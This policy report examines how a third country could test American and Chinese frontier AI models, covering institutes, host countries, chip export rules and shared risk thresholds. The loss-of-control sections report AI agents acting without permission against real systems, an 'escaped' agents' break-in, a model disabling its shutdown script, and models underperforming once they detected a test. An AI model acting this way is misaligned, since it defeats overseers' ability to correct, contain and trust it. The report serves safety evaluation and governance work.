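# Testing AI models from American, European and Chinese developers in a third country, and the prospects for shared safety standards

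## Why a third country would test AI models, and who tests them now

In third-country testing, an institute in one state evaluates an AI model whose developer is subject to another state's laws. States outside the United States and China have the most reason to want this testing, because developers in those two countries build most of the leading models and other governments have to decide whether to allow those models.

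A health ministry in a third country might have to decide whether its hospitals may use either of two models to summarise patient records. One is American and closed, so the hospitals would send text to the company's service and get text back, and outsiders can look inside the model only by special agreement. The other is Chinese and open-weight, which means the company has published the model's trained parameters and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. A financial regulator deciding what its banks may use would face much the same choice. The ministry could ask professional AI testers in the two home states (the states whose law governs the developers and can permit or forbid access to their models), but neither state is a neutral judge.

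The American testing body, CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the job of evaluating "U.S. and adversary SI systems" (SI, for super intelligence, is President Trump's preferred term for AI) and looking for backdoors and covert foreign influence in the adversaries' systems. The centre is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, whose health ministries may well want to regulate AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), slides from March, lists supporting the adoption of American AI abroad among the centre's focus areas.

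The centre's publications also look lopsided. In June 2026 White House officials told it to stop issuing public assessments of models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* that the centre was still not publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials also told the news agency that the centre's connection to the White House had tightened, and that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Yet NIST's page on the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. A ministry abroad may therefore find an American government report on the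 Chinese model in its pair but nothing recent on the American one.

Chinese testers also have ties to their country's government and AI industry. According to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest), the Shanghai AI Laboratory primarily aims to support the country's AI industry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside the industry ministry. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that Chinese evaluations partly test for output that the government considers harmful to China's national image, which is of little use to a hospital.

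None of this implies that testers in either country falsify results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, credits the American centre with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But when a home state reports no problem, the ministry, as an outsider, cannot tell whether that state's testers found none, never looked, or had to keep quiet.

### The basic terms

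An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account controls that developers use to try to prevent misuse.

A capability test measures how far a model can get with a task when nothing restricts it, so developers frequently give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as CAISI, the American centre's previous name, said in a May 2026 release. Britain's AI Security Institute compared the capabilities of open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese and open-weight, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

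In a safeguard test, the model's protections stay on and testers try to break them. Marta Granados Hernández, writing in 2026 for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reports that the British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users get help with biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025.

The ministry needs to know whether a test measures a model's capabilities or its safeguards. A closed model that is both highly capable and well guarded may look alarming in a capability test and safe in a safeguard test. Safeguard results matter less for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the parameters can retrain it to refuse less, and account controls can't restrict a copy on someone's own machine.

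The GPT-5 work was a pre-deployment test, which means that testers evaluated the model before its developer released it. Timing matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. For closed models, timing determines whether the developer learns of a fault while it is still easy to fix.

A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer or a state must act. The thresholds now in law mostly use the amount of arithmetic done in training as a stand-in for that level. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times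 higher, at 10^26. Such numbers are attractive because regulators can apply them before anyone has tested a model. But the health ministry can learn from them only that a model is large, so a threshold for use in hospitals would have to refer to what testers found.

"Western" and "Eastern" models are, in practice, mostly American and Chinese. Schwab and colleagues apply California's training-compute threshold to published estimates as of 30 July 2026 to decide which jurisdictions host a frontier developer, and they find none among the twenty they mapped. The twenty include France and Canada, where Mistral and Cohere train and release general-purpose models but fall below the threshold. They also include Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its London laboratory but an American parent. The threshold measures computing power, not ability,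 so it may understate the ability of a developer that trains efficiently. Still, the country that hosts a test will usually be judging models it did not help develop.

### The bodies that test models now

The UK AI Security Institute is the most active tester outside the two home states. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and grew out of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It receives models before release under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. By CEPA's count it has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, and it publishes methods and findings through Inspect, its open-source testing platform. It cannot impose a decision on a company or on another part of government, so its influence comes from its expertise and funding. In October 2026 the government planned a further £120 million for it,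 according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 30 November, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries.

Its American counterpart began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under the Biden administration. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it had become CAISSI. Since May 2026 all five large American developers (Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic) have had voluntary agreements to give it unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By that month it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The executive order of 2 June also contains a voluntary framework, under which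 developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A bill that two members of Congress introduced on 10 November would make review compulsory but assign it to the National Security Agency, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The centre has $10 million a year, which the Associated Press reckons is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and in November it had no permanent head.

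The European Union has gone beyond voluntary agreements with a law that requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under this law. Schwab and colleagues found no such binding duty in the other jurisdictions they mapped, which did not include the United States or China. Almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on its findings. They also cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that repeated delays have weakened the European law and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile.

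Singapore and Japan each have an AI safety institute, but neither country can require a foreign developer to submit a model for evaluation. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has concentrated on how to test a whole AI system in realistic use, including its data and surroundings, rather than the model alone. The results of such tests would be close to what a hospital would want to know. Japan leads a project on AI safety among the G7 governments.

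China's official counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, which its founders launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name describes a research network. Singer and colleagues found that, unlike the British institute, it is a coalition of existing institutions with no laboratory of its own. Its main job is to represent China in discussions abroad and advise the government at home, and as of June 2025 it did not test models. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leading figures include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. They say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues think the claim is credible but could not establish the exact relationship, so a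 foreign institute cannot be sure whom an agreement with CnAISDA would bind.

The testing happens among the members:

- CAICT runs a platform called Fangsheng, which checks models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality", among other things. It also has a leading role in the industry's own alliance, and so probably a good deal of sway over Chinese developers.
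- The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and has published SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also evaluates models, and develops them.

The Shanghai laboratory's weapons questions overlap with what the British and American institutes test. A third country could build on this overlap, though Singer and colleagues found the quality and nature of the Chinese evaluations sometimes unclear.

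An international forum links many of the government institutes. Ten members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that in December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. It had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in 2026. China is not a member, and neither are Brazil and Israel, which have set up institutes since the Network was founded. The Network's first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators coincided with the Seoul meeting, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open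 questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it. Chinese testers can read the guidance, but China was not among the members that agreed it.

### Testing, comparing and relying

Cross-border testing poses three separate problems for the health ministry, though discussions of the subject tend to treat them as one. The ministry's testers have to get access to the models, they have to be able to compare the results for the two models, and others have to be willing to rely on the findings. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others.

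Testers can download the Chinese model, but for access to the American one they depend on its developer and, ultimately, on the US government. In September 2026 the British institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Press reports that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was over. By October the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident but said that a country reliant on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A smaller host country should expect less than Britain, which is a close American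 ally and has the best-funded institute.

Suppose the ministry's testers have access to both models. They have the Chinese model's parameters and can remove its refusals, but they reach the American model through a service with its filters running. If the Chinese model then scores as more dangerous, the difference in access may explain part of the gap. Unequal effort at elicitation distorts a comparison in the same way. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and a computing budget to draw out a model's full ability. The Network's guidance covers these matters, including the settings a model uses to generate answers and the criteria for scoring them, and its members have run joint exercises to see how closely their results agree. The British cyber study suggests that a careful institute can compare Chinese open-weight and American closed models on one scale, at least for one kind of skill.

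The people who receive a test report decide whether to rely on it. OpenAI relied on the British findings about GPT-5 when it repaired the faults. A neighbouring government might rely on the ministry's report informally, by reading it, or formally, through the kind of recognition that states already give one another's product tests. It might also ignore the report, however sound. That can happen even within a single government, as Transformer's account of the American decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models illustrates. CAISI's staff appear to have tested the model days before it went offline, and CAISI's head had reportedly been briefed on the technical capabilities, but the evaluations seem to have had little influence on the officials and advisers who made the decision.

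## Choosing the host country and securing the institute's independence

Few governments have the money or staff to build an institute of their own that tests models for their hospitals and banks, and any that did would have to bargain with the developers alone. One country could instead host an institute whose reports many governments use. Those governments will want to know who pays for the institute and who can stop it from publishing its findings.

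### What a host needs

The host needs working relations with both the United States and China, because either can delay the work. Britain found this in the autumn of 2026, when its institute lost and then regained access to the newest American models. China has less control over models that anyone can download. But an institute that wants to test a Chinese model before its release, or to have a fault fixed, needs the developer's cooperation, which Beijing could discourage.

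The institute's technical staff must be able to contain models as well as test them. In July 2026, the British institute and two developers each published accounts of AI agents that acted without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the British institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A host with inexperienced testers would put its own networks and its neighbours' at risk.

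Testers also need enough computing power to run open-weight models on their own machines and to put equal effort into every model they compare. Most of the suitable chips fall under American export law, so a host country's supply depends partly on the US government.

The institute needs legal protection for confidential material, such as unreleased models and lists of ways past a model's safeguards, because a developer's rivals or criminals would want it. If the host country's courts or intelligence services can force the institute to hand this material over, developers will share less.

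A large market gives developers a reason to cooperate with a country that, as Schwab and colleagues put it, can neither license nor tax them. How much influence a large market provides is disputed. Schwab and colleagues report one view that strict rules in one place change little elsewhere, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documents only for the strict market. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that separate versions for separate markets would cost too much. A testing institute can operate under either view, because letting its staff test a model requires little more from the developer than extra paperwork and doesn't require changing the model.

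Finally, the institute must be independent of the host government's industrial plans. Much AI policy in the countries that Schwab and colleagues mapped aims to secure computing power, skills and a domestic industry. A ministry trying to persuade an American company to build a data centre has a motive to delay a bad report on that company's model.

### Pax Silica and WAICO

The United States and China have each formed a group of countries on AI, and a host's place in these groups affects how both home states see it. The American group, Pax Silica, works to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It had 24 members in September 2026, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026). Singapore was a founding signatory in December 2025. The founding declaration is not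 binding, according to *新加坡将考虑世界人工智能合作组织邀请 同时维持与其他国际组织联系* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, ten African states and twelve Asian ones, signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports. WAICO plans to coordinate governance rules and technical standards, so its work is closer to testing than Pax Silica's is.

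The United States and China have both reportedly pressed other countries to choose between them. The Straits Times cites a Reuters report of 16 August that Washington was preparing to tell a dozen countries that they essentially had to pick sides, and that joining the Chinese group would shut them out of Pax Silica. It also cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese officials had lobbied Southeast Asian governments heavily and offered them "exclusive privileges". These are press accounts of private diplomacy, and it is hard to tell how firm the American warning was. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, according to *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS. But that article was published on 7 August, before the reported warning, so Kazakhstan's membership of both doesn't show that the United States would let another country join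 both.

Singapore has so far avoided the choice. Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar became founding members of WAICO, while Singapore, Vietnam, Thailand, Timor-Leste and the Philippines stayed out. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes the split to the countries' different needs and technology partnerships and finds no clear regional division. On 9 September Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, told Parliament that the country was considering an invitation to WAICO and that comparing initiatives was not very meaningful. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Singapore holds a cyber dialogue with the United States and a separate digital policy dialogue with China. Teo said it was too early to know which standards bodies would become influential, and for now her government is watching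 whether their standards can work together.

If Singapore joins WAICO and the warning is real, Washington could become less willing to let an institute there test American models. If Singapore declines, Chinese developers have another reason to see it as an American partner. A host that stays undecided keeps both relationships for a while, but perhaps not for the years an institute needs to build a reputation.

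### The American chip rule of November 2026

Singapore became subject to new American controls on AI chips despite being a founding member of Pax Silica. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published them on 19 November 2026, and they took effect the same day. Since 2023 Chinese companies had been unable to buy the most advanced American chips lawfully, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* (2026).

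Under one part of the rule, anyone who sends specified advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within those countries, now needs a licence. The requirement applies whatever the buyer wants the chips for, as the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. A supplier would therefore need a licence to send these chips to a Singaporean institute whether the institute planned to run Chinese models, American models or both. BIS decides case by case and weighs how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with American officials, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

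Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt from the licence if the supplier files monthly reports. The institute could probably avoid the licence by renting capacity from an American company's data centre in Singapore. But it would then depend on an American company, and therefore on American law, for the machines it uses to test that company's competitors.

The other part applies worldwide and depends on who uses the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) "to or for" companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, times the number of bits in each operation, and the limit applies to the combined TPP of all the chips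 concerned. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, according to the calculation in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). For the newer B200, the number is 334.

None of this appears to prevent an institute from running Chinese models on American chips. Whether a licence is required depends on where the chips go and who receives their computing power. The law firms that have analysed the rule do not mention a model's origin as a ground for requiring one. Testers who download GLM-5.2, run it on their own machines and publish the results give no computing power to a Chinese company.

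Joint work with a Chinese developer is riskier, because BIS reads the word "for" broadly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the control extends to a customer outside China that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them or provides models to it. Testers sometimes retrain a model to draw out its full ability. If they gave the retrained version to its Chinese developer, BIS might count the computing power as provided for that company. A written report of faults looks safer, since it isn't a model, but the institute should get that confirmed before the work starts.

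The institute itself would rarely use close to 758 chips. But the count covers all the access that Chinese companies receive at a data centre and at others linked to it, so an institute that rents space in a building full of Chinese customers could lose capacity because of their use.

An older control could affect much smaller set-ups. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says that this has always included cases where such an entity is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. If Shanghai AI Laboratory staff logged in to a third country's machines for a joint exercise and used most of their capacity, the exports that supplied those machines might have needed a licence. The institute could not avoid this by using machines owned by a Chinese company's local subsidiary, because BIS guidance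 of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the licence requirement covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered*, 2026).

The rule may change. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the government can add countries to the list of five, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule, because the bureau earlier backed a bill that would have granted power over remote access, and Congress has not passed that bill. The rule also formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exporting model parameters.

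### Four possible hosts

Singapore, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and South Korea each meet some of the requirements.

**Singapore** has an AI safety institute and open channels to both home states. Schwab and colleagues report that the country's official framework for generative AI proposes baseline safety tests and, eventually, a way to accredit testers. But Singapore is a market of about six million people, and its chip supply is now uncertain. On 17 November its ministries said they were exploring with American officials how to arrange "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Any such arrangement would presumably need to include a public institute. The United Arab Emirates has already negotiated an arrangement that lets preapproved organisations transfer chips to one another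 without a licence.

Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong also offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use their chips. He said the government knew exactly how data centres there used them. That openness may help with licences, but a Chinese developer would want to know whether American inspectors could enter a room where its unreleased model was running.

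**The United Kingdom** already has the experienced staff that the others would have to recruit or train. The British institute's published approach covers human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Schwab and colleagues collected evaluation provisions from twenty jurisdictions, and only the British approach and the European code mention such testing. Britain is also outside the five-country chip rule and has a market of nearly 70 million people. However, Chinese developers might reasonably hesitate to give the institute an unreleased model, because Britain belongs to Pax Silica and the institute is part of the ministry responsible for the country's technology industry.

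**Switzerland** has long hosted organisations that rival states share. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency in Geneva, has set up a commission on the beneficial use of AI whose members include Americans and Chinese. Chips sent to Switzerland do not need the new country-based licence. Switzerland is not a member of the International Network, so the Swiss would have to build most of the institute from scratch. Schwab and colleagues found no definition of general-purpose AI in any Swiss instrument, so the institute's founding document would have to say which models it covers. Switzerland has about nine million people, which makes it a small market for developers.

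**South Korea** has an institute in the International Network and a relevant law, the Framework Act. Schwab and colleagues list Article 30 of the Act as one of only two binding provisions on evaluation in their sample that apply to whoever built the model. Yet they count only the European Union's duty on developers as binding, so the Korean article may be weaker than the listing suggests. The Act's risk duties cover areas including public health and financial stability, so they are close to the questions a health ministry or a bank regulator would ask, but the Act does not name catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. South Korea has over 50 million people and, like Britain, is outside the five-country licence. It is also in Pax Silica, and its largest companies sell memory chips to the AI industry, so its government has a commercial interest in how that industry fares.

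### Who can overrule the institute

Even a well-placed host can set up an institute that nobody trusts. In June 2026 the White House told the American centre to stop publishing assessments, and a minister in a third country could do the same under pressure from a trading partner. How easily a minister could do so depends on the institute's form.

| Form | Who pays | Who appoints the head | Who can overrule it |
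|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | The host's taxpayers | A minister or senior official | The minister or head of government |
| Treaty body | Member states | A council of the members | The council, or any one member if decisions must be unanimous |
| University institute or non-profit | Donors, research grants or fees | The university or a board of trustees | The board; funders can also withdraw money |

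A government body is the quickest to set up and can work with the host's security services, but it is the least protected from interference by ministers. The British and American institutes are both government bodies.

A treaty body can have legal immunity for its premises and documents, which would ease some of the developers' fears about confidential material. But if the United States and China both joined, each would probably want a way to block reports on its own companies' models. If neither joined, the treaty would secure the institute's independence but wouldn't get it any closed models to test. WAICO is already an intergovernmental body, but Washington would see an institute within it as biased, just as Beijing would see one within Pax Silica.

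A well-drafted charter can prevent ministers from giving orders to a university institute or a non-profit. The main threat to its independence is funding, especially where developers pay for their own tests. Of the 136 evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 allow or require self-assessment and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Existing outside checks mostly come from older fields of regulation. In Dubai's financial centre, for instance, a data protection commissioner accredits the bodies that certify AI systems. A host country could similarly have an existing regulator, rather than the funders, decide whether a non-profit is competent.

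The budgets of existing institutes suggest what a host would have to spend. The American centre's budget is $10 million a year, which implies about $80 million for the British institute, on the Associated Press's reckoning. Britain's planned extra £120 million would pay for the American centre for more than a decade. Yet the American centre has completed dozens of evaluations, so a host with only $10 million could still do useful work on a few well-chosen questions. It would lack advantages such as the American centre's agreements with developers and its parent agency's many measurement specialists.

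Whatever form the institute takes, its founding law or charter can make interference harder. A budget fixed for several years would stop a minister from punishing the institute for a report by cutting its money the next year. A publication deadline that ministers could extend only in writing and on stated security grounds would at least let outsiders see that someone had held a report back.

Giving both home states seats on the board might also build trust, but the chip rule complicates this. Data centres abroad must now check whether people or organisations in China own or control their customers, directly or indirectly, and Holland & Knight warn that a data centre's failure to provide enough information counts against the chip supplier. A Chinese member with one vote among many should be easy to explain, but an institute that China half owned, or whose decisions it could veto, might struggle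 to rent American chips.

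## Deciding which risks and limits both sides could share

Once the institute has a host and a charter, its staff have to decide what to test for. The American and Chinese governments are more likely to take its reports seriously if both already accept that the risks they cover are real. Accepting the same risks is only one meaning of a "shared standard", though, and it leaves much undecided.

A shared list of risks means that both sides name the same dangers, which requires almost nothing of a government. A shared method means that testers in either country set a model the same tasks under the same conditions and get roughly the same score, which is the aim of the International Network's guidance. A shared threshold means that both sides agree on the score at which someone must act and on what the action is, such as delaying a release, so it can keep a company's product off the market.

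### One cyber risk, two responses

The United States and China both regard AI-assisted cyber attack as a danger. On 13 September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Anthropic was also cautious with Mythos, giving it to selected institutions in April and to the wider public only after adding guardrails, according to *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) by the Tsinghua University academic Dong Ting.

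Suppose the two sides also agreed on a method, and the institute found that a new model could break into a simulated company network without human help in six out of ten attempts. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model's cyber capability as "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing the model. If the simulated network was realistic, a model with that success rate might well be rated "High", and OpenAI would probably add filters, check accounts and limit the riskiest functions to a short list of customers.

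A Chinese open-weight developer could accept the same score and publish the model anyway. Chinese developers promote open weights partly by arguing that security teams can inspect the models, modify them and use them for defence. In a case that supports this argument, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, used China's GLM-5.2 to analyse a July break-in by escaped OpenAI agents after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, The Straits Times reports. China's official AI safety framework also treats uneven AI development as part of the cyber problem, because it upsets the balance of security capabilities. On that reasoning, restricting a strong model to a few American customers could make the danger worse.

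Attackers can also download a published model, which is a drawback of the Chinese response. But the two sides would accept the same score and disagree about how to respond to it, and better testing couldn't settle that disagreement.

### What the documents cover

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, is the broadest of the main documents. TC260 released it on 14 September with guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

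The framework is guidance, Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express in September. China's binding rules are mainly in the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, which apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. Zhao points out that publishing a model's parameters may not clearly count as offering such a service. A Chinese model that a foreign health ministry downloads may therefore never have gone through the security assessment that a Chinese chatbot needs.

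The other Chinese document is a voluntary frontier risk framework, first published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which a model should never cross.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. American developers write their own frameworks and can revise them at any time, so an institute that borrows from one should cite the version. The table uses OpenAI's framework from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

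| Risk | TC260 framework 3.0 | Interim Measures | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | EU code of practice | OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Listed, including attacks that an AI agent starts on its own | No specific test | Yellow and red lines | One of four named risks | Thresholds in both |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Covered, on OhmyNews' reading | No specific test | Yellow and red lines for biological threats | Named risk | Thresholds in both |
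| Loss of human control | Listed, including deception of evaluators | No specific test | Yellow and red lines | Named risk | Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research; Google DeepMind also covers models that resist control |
| Harmful content | Listed | Banned | Large-scale manipulation only | Harmful manipulation only | Manipulation at Google DeepMind; otherwise left to terms of use |
| Political content | Listed | Banned where it offends against state power, national unity or "core socialist values" | No line set | Not a named risk | No threshold |
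| Binding? | No | Yes, for public services in mainland China | No | No, but the AI Act duties behind it are | Self-imposed; California's Senate Bill 53 makes large developers publish and follow a framework |

The entry on weapons in the TC260 column relies on a South Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, which finds that the framework includes all the catastrophic risks in the American debate. The framework's 2025 version explicitly named nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

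The documents overlap most on cyber attack and loss of control. TC260 warns, much as an American or British tester might, of models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. It cites industry reports that one model altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, that others deliberately performed worse once they detected a test, and that some broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to score better. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes safety evaluations harder to rely on.

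Chinese concern about losing control of AI has grown over several years. A 2024 version of the framework already said that future AI might copy itself and seek power. In mid-November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

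The documents are much further apart on thresholds. OpenAI's levels depend on what a model can do. TC260 grades risk by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is, with five grades according to OhmyNews. A model with modest capabilities in a national hospital network might therefore get a high Chinese grade without ever reaching an American threshold. The European code lets each developer define its own risk levels and decide which are acceptable, so there is no common threshold even under a binding law.

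The Shanghai framework is closer than TC260's to the American frameworks. It recommends routine release for models below the yellow line, stronger protections and controlled release for those between the yellow and red lines, and suspending development or release for those beyond the red line. A third country could compare these lines with OpenAI's levels and look for scores that would trigger both. OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so a threshold that Chinese competitors also observed would remove one of its reasons for relaxing them.

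The Chinese rules that set a test, a pass mark and a consequence for failing mostly concern content. Under the security requirements that TC260 published in February 2024 to support the Interim Measures, developers must sample at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. A model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A company that cannot satisfy the regulator may be unable to launch its service. The binding rules set no comparable pass mark for cyber attack or loss of control.

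This may change for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. China has begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for them, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the final text includes tests for agents that bypass safeguards, a third country could compare a Chinese legal requirement with the European and American documents.

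Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to write such recommendations together. Zeng, from Beijing, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Cambridge, led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report for the World Internet Conference. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, the industry ministry's think tank CAICT and the British Standards Institution, among many others. The report recommends that countries coordinate their evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds that developers or governments set in advance, and a way to roll the system back or shut it down. The report does not represent the position of any country or contributor, but it is useful evidence that specialists from both sides can put their names to the same general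 approach.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The official texts from 2026 commit the two governments to little more than talks. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a long fact sheet the White House published after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. Only the Chinese side announced an agreement on AI. On 19 May, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

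In September, the US and Chinese governments both announced in writing a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said they would cover risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. China's Foreign Ministry called them the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, although the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence".

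Neither text mentions testing. The plan to discuss it comes from a speech by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also hoped that each would alert the other to serious incidents, but he made no commitment to limit the technology, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, which cites CNBC. An exchange of practices could help the two sides develop a shared method, but it would not require either government to accept the other's results or stop a release.

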